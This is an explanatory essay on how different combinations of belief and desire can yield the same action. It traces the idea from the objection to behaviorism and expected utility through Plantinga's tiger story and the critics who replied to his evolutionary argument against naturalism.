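# How different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same adaptive behavior

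## Why an action does not reveal a belief by itself

People usually explain an action by citing a belief and a desire. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. If she thought the fridge was empty, or didn't want a beer, this explanation would fail. Inferring the belief and desire from the action is harder. The two produce the action together, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other and leave the action the same. A false belief can therefore lead, with a different desire, to the same action as a true one.

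The best-known example comes from the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who in 1993 imagined a prehistoric man named Paul who wants to pet a tiger and runs away from it because he thinks that is how to pet it. The idea that an action does not reveal a belief by itself is older than this example. It also matters in decision theory, the study of rational choice, and in machine learning, where researchers try to infer a trained system's goals from its behavior.

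### Belief, desire and means-end belief

A belief represents the world as being some way, so it can be true or false. A desire sets what an agent, such as a person or animal, tries to bring about, so it can be satisfied or frustrated, but not true or false. A belief that doesn't match the world is wrong, whereas an unsatisfied desire gives the agent a reason to change the world. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses it to divide belief-like attitudes from desire-like ones.

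People do not always try to get what they want. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and is unwilling to go shopping. Partly because of such cases, the most widely held theory treats a desire as a disposition to act, a tendency that other things can block.

Suppose Maria takes an umbrella as she leaves the house. She believes it will rain, she wants to stay dry, and she believes that carrying an umbrella will keep her dry. The second belief is a means-end belief, a belief that doing one thing will bring about another. It is easy to overlook because almost everyone shares it, but without it Maria would have no reason to take the umbrella. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, argues that the only mental states an action needs are a desire and a suitable means-end belief. On that view, Maria's belief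 about the rain matters because it supports her belief that the umbrella will keep her dry.

People with different beliefs and desires can use an umbrella just as Maria does. Her neighbor expects a cloudless day and takes an umbrella because he burns easily and wants shade. From across the street he looks just like Maria, though he believes the opposite about the weather. A third person wants to get soaked and believes that an open umbrella draws the rain down on whoever stands under it. Her desire is the reverse of Maria's and her belief about how to satisfy it is false, but the two cancel out, so she puts up her umbrella in the rain and stays as dry as Maria does.

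### The objection to behaviorism

In the 1950s philosophers used this point against logical behaviorism, the view that a statement about someone's mental states means the same as a statement about how that person tends to behave. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), "Amelia is thirsty" would mean something like "if someone offers Amelia water, she will tend to drink it". The theory was attractive because it could explain how children learn words like "thirsty" and how people apply them to one another, since people can see what others do but not what is in their minds.

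The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated belief the same way in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his example, a gardener who expects rain does not fetch the watering can, keeps a coat within reach and plants out extra seedlings. On Ryle's account, expecting rain is roughly a tendency to do such things.

Peter Geach replied in *Mental Acts* (1957) that Ryle's description works only because the reader assumes that the gardener wants the garden to do well (quoted in Place, *Ryle's Behaviorism*, 1999). A disgruntled servant who wanted it ruined could expect the same rain and behave differently. Geach's other example is Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century writer, who did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter. Johnson may have begun by standing bareheaded, waiting for an approaching shower. If so, he expected rain as much as any gardener did, but an onlooker who did not know he wanted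 to do penance could not have recognized that expectation.

Geach argued only that no behavior expresses a belief unless we specify what the person wants. Place notes that many others have added the converse, that wants don't predict behavior unless we specify the person's beliefs about how to satisfy them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* illustrates both points with an umbrella. The desire to stay dry will lead you to carry one only if you believe it might rain, and that belief will lead you to carry one only if you want to stay dry.

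Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, reached the same result in the same year by trying to construct the definition a behaviorist would need. In *Perceiving*, he asks whether anyone can define a psychological attitude without using other psychological terms. He picks expectation because it is one of the simplest attitudes and the most likely to be definable in this way. Under the candidate definition, a person expects an event if he is in a bodily state that the event would fulfill, or that would be disrupted if the event did not happen, where disruption is something like surprise or shock.

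Chisholm then applies the definition to Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railroad station within twenty-five minutes. Meeting her ought to fulfill Jones's state. But Jones may meet his aunt and take her for someone else. He may think the railroad station is the bus terminal, in which case finding her there will surprise him. He may not care much about his aunt, or he may have more pressing desires than finding her. One can repair the definition each time, by adding that Jones recognizes her, that he knows where he is, or that he is looking for her and has no stronger desire. But every repair uses a word for a belief or a desire, which the definition was meant to avoid. Philosophers now call this problem the "intentional circle".

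In a footnote to the same chapter, Chisholm responds to R. B. Braithwaite, a British philosopher who had proposed that to believe something is to act in a way that will tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief is true, and will not if it is false. Chisholm's counterexample is the people who went over Niagara Falls wishing to survive and correctly believing that the water at the bottom was deep. Their belief was true, but they still acted in a way that did not tend to satisfy their desire. This is the opposite of Paul's case, and it means that the success or failure of an act is a poor guide to the truth of any single belief behind it.

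Place does not accept that the objection refutes Ryle. He compares belief and desire with voltage and resistance. By Ohm's law, nobody can predict a current from the voltage alone or the resistance alone, but physicists do not conclude that either one is unreal. This seems a fair defense of the claim that beliefs and desires are dispositions, but it does not help an observer work out which belief and desire produced an action. A current of two amperes could come from ten volts across five ohms or from twenty volts across ten ohms. An electrician can find out which by measuring the voltage separately or by putting in a resistor of known value. It is much less clear how someone watching behavior could separate belief from desire.

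Many philosophers moved from behaviorism to functionalism, which defines each mental state by its relations to sensory input, behavior and other mental states. On this view, the belief that it will rain involves a tendency to take an umbrella if one also wants to stay dry. Functionalists therefore accept that beliefs and desires must be defined together.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the American philosopher Ned Block restates the objection with the example of a man who wants an ice cream cone. The man will grasp the cone only if he knows what it is and does not suspect that someone is offering him a tube of axle grease as a joke. He must also have no stronger conflicting desire, such as a wish not to owe anyone a favor. Block concludes that if a person's dispositions depend on a group of mental states, different groups may produce the same dispositions.

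A disposition covers what a person would do in other circumstances as well as what the person does now. Maria and her neighbor both carry umbrellas, but they would act differently on the first overcast afternoon. Hilary Putnam, however, imagined a community of "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves to suppress every sign of it, so no change of circumstances would reveal it. Putnam's case shows that watching someone for longer may not be enough to reveal a mental state. Because pain is a sensation, the example does not establish that two whole systems of belief and desire could match so completely in behavior.

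### Expected utility

Decision theorists represent a belief as a probability, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and a desire as a utility, a number for how much the agent values an outcome. They combine the two in the expected utility of an act, which they calculate by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. According to the orthodox theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it, an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility.

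The umbrella is a stock example here too. The walker in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* would rather not carry one in the sun, but would rather have one in the rain. Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 0.4. With the umbrella, rain is worth 6 to her and sun 8; without it, rain is worth 0 and sun 10. Then:

taking it: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2; leaving it: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.

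The first walker takes the umbrella. A second walker puts the chance of rain at only 0.1, and with the first walker's utilities he would leave the umbrella at home. But he dreads getting soaked and assigns rain without an umbrella a utility of −20. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7.8 for him and leaving it has 7, so he takes it too. His stronger dislike of getting wet makes up for his weaker belief that it will rain, and in some cases a change in one exactly offsets a change in the other.

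### Where the tiger story comes from

Plantinga told the story of Paul in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) as one step in an evolutionary argument against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He does not object to evolution itself, and thinks God could have guided it.

*An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (Plantinga, 2000) concerns whether human faculties such as perception and memory are reliable, meaning that they yield mostly true beliefs. Natural selection favors adaptive behavior, which raises an organism's chance of surviving and reproducing, and it affects beliefs only through what they lead the organism to do. Plantinga therefore argues that if nobody guided evolution, the probability that it produced reliable faculties is either low or impossible to estimate. He concludes that someone who accepts both naturalism and evolution has a reason to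 doubt every belief those faculties produce, including the belief in naturalism.

To estimate that probability, Plantinga considers how beliefs might relate to behavior. Beliefs might not cause behavior at all. They might cause it only through their physical properties, so that their content (what they are about) makes no difference. Their content might cause behavior that harms the organism. Or, on the common-sense view, their content might cause adaptive behavior. The tiger story belongs to this last case and is meant to show that useful action does not guarantee true belief, even if the content of beliefs guides action.

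The version of Plantinga's larger argument in *Evolution versus Naturalism* depends only partly on the tiger story. On the common-sense view, that the content of beliefs affects behavior, he puts the probability of reliable faculties as high as 0.9, "to concede as much as possible to the opposition". He gives that view a weight of only 0.3. The other 0.7 goes to the possibility that content has no effect, where he puts the probability of reliable faculties at about 0.2. The total is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41, and it is low mainly because of the second possibility. One can therefore ask what the tiger story shows without taking a side on whether God exists.

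### Three separate questions

Plantinga points out a weakness in his story about Paul. Many different combinations of belief and desire could easily produce one of Paul's actions, but it is harder to see how most of his beliefs could be false while his actions in general kept him alive. These are separate questions, and a third concerns whoever is watching him.

The example of the woman who thinks umbrellas attract rain suggests that a false belief can produce a single useful act, provided that she also has an unusual desire that leads her to carry an umbrella.

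It is much harder for false beliefs to produce a lifetime of useful acts than a single one. The same woman will leave the umbrella at home on a day when she needs to keep her papers dry. A false belief that helps her in one situation has to keep helping when her desires and surroundings change, and it has to survive what she learns.

If several combinations of belief and desire fit everything an observer has seen equally well, the observer cannot tell which beliefs and desires produced the behavior. This can happen even when nobody is mistaken. Maria may correctly expect rain on her way home, and her neighbor may correctly expect sun on his own walk, but someone who sees only two people leaving with umbrellas cannot tell what either of them expects.

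## Paul and the tiger: one escape, many explanations

A hungry tiger approaches Paul, and he runs. The ordinary explanation is that he wants to live and believes the tiger will kill him if he stays. Plantinga offers four other explanations in which Paul believes something false but runs just as fast.

| What Paul wants | What he believes about the tiger | Why that makes him run | What he gets wrong | What he gets right |
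|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tiger to eat him | It is unlikely to eat him | He wants to look for a better prospect | This tiger is hungry and would eat him | It is a tiger, and tigers can eat people |
| To pet the tiger | It is a big, friendly cat | He thinks running away from it is the best way to pet it | The tiger isn't friendly, and running away is no way to pet it | There is a big cat in front of him |
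| To keep his weight down | It is an illusion that he often has | He has resolved to run a mile at top speed whenever he has it | The tiger is real | Running keeps his weight down |
| To win a 1600-meter race | Its appearance is the starting signal | He thinks a runner who wants to win should set off at the signal | There is no race, and nobody has given a signal | Something has just appeared, and runners should set off at the signal |

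Only the first Paul wants anything odd. In the other stories he has ordinary desires, such as petting a friendly cat, keeping his weight down or winning a race, but he is mistaken about what the tiger is. His belief about how to get what he wants is false only in the petting story. Running does keep his weight down, and if he wants a hungrier tiger, he is right to look elsewhere.

In most of these stories, Plantinga gives Paul a desire or a mistaken belief that would normally keep him near the tiger, then adds another belief or a resolution that makes him run. If Paul wants a tiger to eat him, he would normally stay where he is, so Plantinga makes him doubt that this one will. If he thinks the tiger is a friendly cat, he would normally walk up to it, so Plantinga has him believe that the way to pet it is to run away. If he thinks it is an illusion, he would normally ignore it, so Plantinga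 has him resolve to run for exercise whenever he sees it. The race story needs no such addition, because a starting signal is already a reason to run.

A second mistake saves Paul only if it cancels the first, and most would not. If he had believed that the way to pet a tiger is to call it over or scratch its ears, the tiger would have killed him.

Paul also gets many things right that the table leaves out. He has to notice the tiger as soon as it comes, and he can't keep running from tigers that aren't there, or he will be too tired to escape the real one. So some state of his must track the tiger, that is, change according to whether a tiger is present, even if the belief that goes with it is false. He must know that the ground is solid, that his legs will carry him, and where the trees are. In the stories about the illusion and the race, he must also pick a direction, since running a mile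 toward the tiger would fulfill his resolution just as well as running a mile away. Plantinga's claim that the first story works "without involving much by way of true belief" holds only if we leave out these ordinary beliefs. One could try to make them false too, but each new mistake would need its own correction.

### From one escape to unreliable faculties

Plantinga uses Paul in an argument about an imaginary population of creatures much like us, on a planet much like Earth. It runs as follows:

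1. Natural selection affects beliefs only through behavior.
2. Many combinations of belief and desire could produce any given adaptive action.
3. In many of those combinations the belief is false.
4. So, unless we know more about these creatures, their adaptive behavior does not entitle us to call it probable that their faculties are reliable.

The British philosopher Stephen Law, in *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. He distinguishes a false belief from an unreliable way of forming beliefs. All four stories are about particular beliefs, but the conclusion is about the faculties that produce beliefs, such as perception and reasoning. If Paul were born wanting to pet tigers and believing that they are cuddly and that the way to pet them is to run away, he would run from them, which is adaptive. But a faculty keeps producing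 new beliefs, and a desire that makes up for one of its mistakes may make the next one fatal.

The tiger story of 1993 concerns a single act. Seven years later, in *Warranted Christian Belief*, Plantinga makes the much stronger claim that many possible systems of belief and desire would "yield the whole course of my behavior", even though most of the beliefs in each were false. The tiger stories don't support this claim, because someone who takes a tiger for a starting signal will need some other mistake to get him to eat, and another to make him come in from the cold. Plantinga supports it with a different kind of example, in which people make the same mistake about everything, such as thinking that every plant and animal is a witch.

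Plantinga concludes that adaptive behavior is "at best a third-rate reason" for thinking one's beliefs mostly true. That is still a reason, and its strength depends on how often creatures that behave adaptively have false beliefs. His third step shows only that this can happen in many ways.

### Counting explanations

We can't work out how likely Paul is to have a false belief by counting the possible explanations of his escape, because the answer depends on how we list them. If the ordinary explanation and Plantinga's four are equally probable, the chance that Paul knows he is running from a dangerous tiger is one in five. But anyone can make up a sixth, for instance that Paul mistakes the tiger for a person he wants to avoid. The chance then falls to one in six, though nothing about Paul has changed. If we instead sort the explanations into those in which he is right about the tiger and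 those in which he is wrong, and treat the two groups as equally probable, the chance is one in two.

All these calculations rely on the Principle of Indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no evidence to choose between them. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, point out that nobody has ever stated a consistent version of it. Probabilities require a measure, which assigns weights to the possibilities, and a list of possibilities doesn't determine those weights. For example, infinitely many false explanations could have a total probability of only 1 percent, if the first had half a percent, the second a quarter of a percent, and each later one half as much as the one before.

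Plantinga rightly says that the question is about "the proportion of true beliefs among adaptive beliefs". He argues that this proportion is low because, for every true adaptive belief, one can easily think of a false one that would be adaptive in the same circumstances. But our ability to think of a belief is little evidence of how often any creature has had it.

Another argument from Paul to unreliable faculties is that if two sets of beliefs produce the same behavior, selection can't favor one over the other, so true beliefs are no more likely to evolve than false ones. Fitelson and Sober show that this conclusion doesn't follow. Once we know that a storm is coming, a low barometer reading doesn't change the chance of rain. If we don't know about the storm, a low reading does make rain more likely, because low readings and storms go together. In the same way, once we know that a set of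 beliefs produces adaptive behavior, its truth may not change its chance of evolving. Without that knowledge, its truth can still raise that chance if true beliefs produce adaptive behavior more often than false ones do.

Suppose that chance variation produces a hundred sets of beliefs, ten mostly true and ninety mostly false. Six of the true sets and nine of the false ones lead to adaptive behavior, and selection keeps those fifteen. The share of mostly true sets rises from 10 percent to 40 percent, even though selection acted only on behavior. If variation had produced fifty of each kind, with the same rates of success, selection would have kept thirty true sets and five false ones, and 86 percent of the survivors would be mostly true.

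These numbers are invented, but they show that Plantinga would need to know both how often false beliefs lead to useful behavior compared with true ones and how many of each kind there were before selection. His critics need to know the same things, because in the first case most survivors have false beliefs even though selection strongly favors true ones. The stories about Paul give no estimate of either.

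### Which beliefs could have evolved

Fitelson and Sober develop the second of these points. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them because no zebra was ever born with a machine gun, not because a gun would be less useful than running. Selection works only on variants that actually occur in a population, and Fitelson and Sober accuse Plantinga of writing as if it worked on every variant he can conceive. They see no reason to think that systems of useful false belief were ever among the variants that occurred.

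In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga replied to them, conceding a mistake in a separate, preliminary argument but not in the main one. His answer about variants appears in Nunley's *A Defense of Alvin Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2005). Plantinga says he doesn't need every conceivable variant. He assumes only that faculties producing mostly false beliefs had a chance of entering the competition "not much lower" than that of faculties producing true ones. His reason is that whenever a true belief is available to a creature, a false one is too.

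This seems right about beliefs but much less clear about faculties. Anyone who can think that a tiger is near can also think that no tiger is near. But a faculty that regularly turned the sight of a tiger into the thought of a starting signal would have to develop somehow, and Plantinga doesn't explain how.

Law gives a reason to think that such faculties would seldom develop. He imagines a creature that sees the shapes of things correctly but is systematically wrong about where they are. The most obvious way to get such a creature is to start with one that sees both shape and position correctly, then add a mechanism that makes everything appear in the wrong place, along with new desires that compensate for the error. But the original creature already behaved adaptively, so these additions would bring no advantage and selection would not favor them. Paul's belief about the race looks like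 a similar case, since he has to pick out the tiger before he can mistake it for something else.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Fitelson and Sober cite on the question of variants, replied to Plantinga that there is a plausible history in which selection favored human minds because their mechanisms produced beliefs that were mostly both true and useful. This reply is better than another list of possibilities because it gives a single explanation for why creatures like Paul succeed at many things, while each of Plantinga's stories explains one success. But a plausible history may not be a probable one, and Fodor would have to show that his was likelier than its rivals before anyone could conclude that human faculties are probably reliable.

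Plantinga replied to Fodor that nobody has explained how the content of a belief could cause behavior if naturalism is true. That may be a serious problem for naturalists, but it doesn't help the tiger story, which depends on the assumption that what Paul believes affects what he does.

### Creatures that already depend on beliefs

In later work Plantinga emphasized that to escape predators, an animal needs something inside it that tracks them and has the right connections to its muscles, but it doesn't need true belief, "or even belief at all". Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, think he conflates two claims. The claim that a creature can survive without beliefs, as bacteria do, doesn't imply that if beliefs direct a creature's actions, those beliefs don't need to be true.

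Plantinga has missed what Boudry and Vlerick call "adaptive path dependency", which they explain with the example of wings. Most organisms get by without flying, but most birds can't, because their ancestors took up flight and their way of life came to depend on it. A broken wing is therefore a serious problem for a bird, even though earthworms do well without wings. Likewise, once a lineage has come to use beliefs to direct its actions, the success of creatures without beliefs is not evidence that it could survive with false ones.

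This is a good answer to the argument from bacteria, but only a partial answer to the argument from Paul. Paul's actions do depend on his beliefs, and Plantinga's point is that false beliefs saved him anyway. To answer this, Boudry and Vlerick also need the premise that true beliefs generally guide action better than false ones. They accept that premise, citing earlier critics of Plantinga, but path dependency does not prove it.

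Boudry and Vlerick also object to the choice between reliable and unreliable faculties, which they consider too crude to describe what evolution is likely to produce. A quick method of judgment may be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Some errors are also much more harmful than others. If Paul runs from ten rustling bushes and only one hides a tiger, nine of his ten beliefs about tigers are false, but running every time saves his life. False beliefs help here in a more ordinary way than in any of the table's examples, without a strange desire or a second mistake. These errors also give no reason to think that Paul is wrong about much else. Boudry and Vlerick accept that evolution can produce false beliefs in such ways, but they add that researchers have found it hard to identify false beliefs that are useful in themselves.

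### The charge of begging the question

Elsewhere in his argument, Plantinga does estimate the probability that a belief is true, assuming materialism, the view that people and their minds are wholly physical. He argues that on this view the truth of a belief makes no difference to whether it is adaptive, so a given adaptive belief has about an even chance of being true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that at least three-quarters of them are true is then less than 1 in 10<sup>58</sup>.

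*Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?* (Marques Segundo, 2023) examines a later version of this reasoning, in which Plantinga imagines worm-like creatures forming the first beliefs. Marques Segundo compares the reasoning to that of a historian who finds reports that an obscure mathematician proved ten theorems. The historian knows nothing else about the mathematician and so gives each proof an even chance of being correct. The chance that all ten are correct is then about one in a thousand, so without looking at any of the proofs, the historian concludes that the mathematician was unreliable.

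Part of the mistake is assuming that the beliefs are independent. Suppose a witness is either always right or always wrong, and we think the two equally likely. Each of her thousand statements has a one-half chance of being true, but so does the whole set, because if one is true the rest are too. Similarly, beliefs that come from the same faculty tend to be right or wrong together, so not knowing whether the faculty is reliable is very different from knowing that it is unreliable.

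Marques Segundo's main charge is that Plantinga assumes what he wants to prove. Suppose a predator is present half the time. Let *h* be the probability that the creature believes a predator is there when one is, and *f* the probability that it believes this when none is. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that its belief is true is:

*h* / (*h* + *f*)

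If the creature believes a predator is present in 95 percent of the cases with one and 5 percent of the cases without one, it is right 95 percent of the time. It is right half the time only if it is just as likely to believe in a predator when there isn't one as when there is. Anyone who starts by giving the creature's beliefs an even chance of being true therefore assumes that they don't respond to predators, which makes the creature unreliable by definition.

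Plantinga could answer that he derived the even chance, rather than assuming it, from the claim that truth makes no difference to whether a belief is adaptive. That answer would bring him back to the barometer. That claim also fits poorly with the tiger stories, which all require a mind that responds to tigers, whatever it believes they are.

Marques Segundo also thinks that Plantinga's argument would not persuade a biologist, because it moves from what is possible to what is probable. An animal could be the fittest in its population without seeing color, but nobody would conclude from this that color vision probably didn't evolve. He suggests that Plantinga build an optimality model, which biologists use to compare the strategies open to an animal by how much each adds to its fitness. For Paul's population, this would mean listing more and less reliable ways of forming beliefs, with the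 advantages and disadvantages of each. Marques Segundo allows that a less reliable way might add more to fitness in some circumstances, for example if it used much less energy. But Plantinga doesn't make this comparison, and the tiger story is not a substitute for it.

### If the probability is unknown

Nunley defends Plantinga's argument but calls this portion the "most vulnerable". He grants that showing a network of false beliefs to be possible does not show it to be likely. His first response is that Plantinga's weighted total can stay low even if this portion fails, so the larger argument does not need the Paul example. His second response counts possibilities again. He says it makes little sense to put the probability of reliable faculties above one half, even if content does guide behavior, because we can imagine far more false descriptions than true ones that would lead to a useful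 act.

Plantinga has a fallback argument that doesn't require counting. He says the probability that our faculties are reliable may be inscrutable, meaning we can't tell what it is, and that this alone gives a naturalist a reason to doubt them. His example is a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates modern technology and deliberately makes some of his instruments unreliable. You can't say how likely it is that yours works. If it reads 30 degrees and you have no other information about the temperature, Plantinga thinks you shouldn't believe the reading.

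Fitelson and Sober reply that not knowing a probability is often no reason to give up a belief. Many people who accept special relativity couldn't say how probable it is given that birds fly, and that gives them no reason to doubt it. Plantinga can fairly answer that birds have nothing to do with relativity, whereas a factory has a lot to do with its thermometers. Fitelson and Sober's better point is that Plantinga assumes naturalists have no other grounds for trusting their faculties. A buyer who had seen the thermometer's readings match the frost on the window for years would have other grounds for trusting it. Plantinga objects that a person has to use her own faculties to check them. This is true, but it applies equally to people who have never heard the Paul example.

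If Plantinga relies on this fallback, he no longer has to show that false beliefs are common among creatures that survive, and he can't cite Paul as evidence that they are.

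## Freddy's rock and the backward reasoner: false beliefs in new situations

A false belief that saved Paul once will keep him alive only if it still leads him to useful actions when circumstances change. The tiger might be standing on his usual escape path, for example, or he might already be up a tree when it arrives, or it might chase him for more than a mile.

| What Paul wants and believes | The tiger stands on his escape route | Paul is already up a tree, out of reach | The tiger chases him for more than a mile |
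|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to live, and thinks the tiger will kill him | He runs another way | He stays in the tree | He keeps running |
| He wants a tiger to eat him, and thinks this one probably won't | He walks past it to look for a hungrier one | He climbs down to look for a hungrier one | He realizes that it does want to eat him, and stops |
| He wants to pet it, and thinks the way to do that is to run away from it | He runs another way | He climbs down so that he can run away from it | He keeps running, unless he starts to doubt the method |
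| He thinks it is an illusion, and has resolved to run a mile whenever he sees it | He may run straight into it | He climbs down to run his mile | He stops after a mile |
| He thinks it is the starting signal for a 1600-meter race | He may run straight into it | He climbs down to start the race | He stops nine meters sooner |

The Paul who wants to live does the right thing every time. The Paul who wants to pet the tiger also does well when it blocks his path, because he thinks he must run away from it and so chooses his direction by where it is. The Pauls who resolve to run a mile or want to win a race have no reason to run in any particular direction. In the tree case, all four mistaken versions die, because each has a reason to set off but no reason to stay out of reach.

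One could repair the stories by adding beliefs. If the tiger is still behind him after a mile, the Paul who is watching his weight might take it for a new illusion and start a second mile. The runner who takes the tiger for a starting signal might think it unlucky to touch one. But each repair covers only one situation, whereas the ordinary Paul can work out what to do in all three from his belief that the tiger will kill him if it catches him.

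Plantinga told these stories about a single escape, so the table doesn't refute them, but it does show how much they leave unexplained. The American philosopher William Ramsey made this complaint in 2002. According to Nunley, Ramsey accepted that an odd desire and a false belief could save Paul when the only danger is a large cat. But he objected that Plantinga had not explained how a faculty that misleads a creature in many contexts could always happen to be paired with desires that make its errors harmless.

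### Freddy's rock

Evan Fales, another American critic of Plantinga, made a similar point with a story about a caveman called Freddy, which Lemos (2003) quotes in full in *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology*. Freddy is carrying a heavy rock that he believes is light and soft, and he believes that a blow from something light and soft will kill a puff adder. When he nearly steps on one of these venomous snakes, he drops the rock on it and survives. Farther along the trail he meets an angry warthog. He still thinks the rock is light, and he believes that dancing on something light drives warthogs away, so he gets up on the rock and dances while the warthog charges.

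Fales concludes that "there are no effective algorithms connecting false belief to appropriate action". Valid reasoning gives a creature with true beliefs such an algorithm, or fixed procedure. Whatever the creature validly infers from those beliefs will also be true, so it can act on a new conclusion without first checking whether doing so is safe. Someone who starts from false beliefs has no such guarantee. If Freddy thinks that the rock is light and that light things sink, he will correctly conclude that it will sink. But if he thinks that light things float, he may try to cross a river on it.

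Lemos goes a little too far in describing the conclusions that people draw from false beliefs as random. A false belief has definite consequences, and anyone who knew all of Freddy's beliefs could work out what he would do. But whether his belief about the rock helps or harms him depends on which other belief he combines it with, and he will combine it with many.

The story is no better than Plantinga's as evidence of how often false beliefs are fatal. Fales gave Freddy a belief about warthogs that gets him into trouble, but could just as easily have given him one that gets him out of it. It is also hard to see how Freddy could keep thinking the rock is light while carrying it. The moral depends instead on the difference between reasoning from truths, where one rule works for every new case, and reasoning from falsehoods, where somebody would have to arrange each success separately.

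According to Nunley, Fales therefore asked for three things from anyone who thinks that false beliefs could produce adaptive behavior in general. They should describe a procedure by which false beliefs combine to produce the right behavior on one occasion, and show that it also works on other occasions, when the creature combines those beliefs with different ones. If they rely on self-destructive desires, they should also explain how those desires evolved.

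The demand about desires is hard to meet. A wish to be eaten is fatal to a creature that sees tigers for what they are, so the strange desire would have to appear at about the same time as the strange beliefs that keep the creature away from tigers. Otherwise, the desire would die out before the beliefs arrived. In his answer to Fales, which Nunley accepts, Plantinga avoids this problem by giving up strange desires and imagining creatures that make the same mistake about everything.

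### The hominid who reasons backward

Law asks a more general question than Fales. In his 2010 paper distinguishing false beliefs from unreliable ways of forming them, he supposes that each of several faculties in turn is faulty, and looks for a set of inborn desires that would make the resulting behavior adaptive.

He begins with a common reasoning mistake called affirming the consequent: "if P, then Q; Q; therefore P". Its conclusions are sometimes true and sometimes false. In a species highly prone to this mistake, one member might reason that if jumping out of planes is unsafe, then jumping out of balloons is unsafe; jumping out of balloons is unsafe; so jumping out of planes is unsafe. Another might reason that if jumping out of planes is safe, then it is safe with a parachute; it is safe with a parachute; so jumping out of planes is safe.

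The second member of this species thinks he would survive the jump, while the first knows she wouldn't. If they want to live, the second is in danger of jumping. If they want to die, he has no reason to jump, but the first will. The same desire can therefore keep one alive and lead the other to jump, even though both reason in the same way.

This fallacy is only sometimes wrong, which may make it hard for desires to correct for it. Perhaps they could correct for a method of reasoning that was wrong every time. A clock that is always two hours slow is more useful than one whose error changes each day, because its owner can correct for it. To test this idea, Law imagines two hominids. A reasons by induction, so he expects things to go on as they have in the past. B reasons by counter-induction and expects the opposite.

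A and B both notice that hominids who eat usually go on living and that those who stop eating die. A concludes that he will live if he eats. B concludes that eating will probably kill him and that he will live if he stops. If A wants to live and B wants to die, both will eat. So far this is the kind of case Plantinga's argument needs, because B's inverted desire makes up for his inverted belief.

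Both then notice that hominids who hunt and gather get food and that the others get none. A concludes that he should hunt and gather. B concludes that hunting and gathering will leave him with nothing to eat, and that food will come to him if he does neither. He wants food because he thinks it will kill him, so he stays at home waiting for it and probably starves.

Law stops at two inferences, but a third makes the pattern clearer. Suppose that people who walk to the hills end up hunting and people who stay in camp don't. B concludes that if he walks to the hills he won't hunt. The table shows what he does at each step, and what he would do if he reasoned the same way but wanted to live.

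| Act | Beliefs that connect it with living or dying | B wants to die | B wants to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 1 | He eats | He refuses to eat |
| Hunting | 2 | He refuses to hunt | He hunts |
| Walking to the hills | 3 | He goes | He stays in camp |

Each belief in the chain reverses the real connection, and two reversals cancel out. Wanting to die adds one more reversal. So a B who wants to die does the right thing only when the number of beliefs in the chain is odd, and a B who wants to live does so only when it is even. Staying alive requires acts of both kinds, so each B fails at some necessary step. The B who wants to die will walk to the hills but won't hunt when he gets there. The B who wants to live would hunt if he were already there, but wouldn't eat what he caught.

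B can't learn from experience that he is wrong, either. A person with an ordinary false belief about food might notice after a few meals that nothing bad had happened, but B takes each meal he survives as another reason to expect that the next one will kill him.

### Two different difficulties

Law draws two conclusions of unequal strength from these cases. One is that natural selection can fit inborn desires only to circumstances that earlier generations met, but a creature that reasons will often draw conclusions that none of its ancestors drew. Much of the point of reasoning is that it lets a creature deal with new problems within its own lifetime. So even if some desire would make a particular false conclusion harmless, selection couldn't have supplied that desire in advance.

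He also concludes that for some faculties no set of desires would work, even one chosen by someone who knew everything the creature would ever infer. The desire that makes B eat also keeps him from hunting. Because this is a claim about what is possible, it would rule out compensating desires however they came about.

This second claim goes too far as it stands, because it assumes that B does everything in order to live or die. If he also loved hunting for its own sake and craved the taste of meat, he would hunt and eat regardless of what he thought the results would be. Enough such cravings, one for each useful act, could keep him alive. But he would then be acting on instinct, and his bad reasoning about means and ends would have no effect on what he did.

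Selection probably wouldn't preserve such an arrangement. Fales, as summarized by Nunley, pointed out that brains capable of forming beliefs require large heads and make birth difficult. If B's cravings alone produced his adaptive behavior, he would do just as well without the part of his brain that draws conclusions. And when a fishing net first became more useful than a spear, he would have no craving to make a net. The problem of new situations is therefore the more dependable of Law's two points.

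A creature that wants food, safety and mates, and reasons reliably about how to get them, can use the same few desires whether its reasoning takes one step or ten. Law therefore thinks selection would probably favor reliable inference over unreliable kinds, though he describes this argument only as a sketch.

### Failures of memory and perception

Law extends his argument to memory and perception, since good reasoning is of little use to a creature that misremembers or misperceives its surroundings. In his memory example, a hominid knows that she will live if she eats and die if she doesn't. Later, because her memory is poor, she believes that eating will kill her and that not eating will keep her alive. If she wants to die, she will now eat, but the same desire would have made her starve while her memory was still accurate. She would survive if her desire reversed when her memory failed,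 but that would require a mechanism to track which of her memories were wrong, and a creature with such a mechanism could simply remember correctly.

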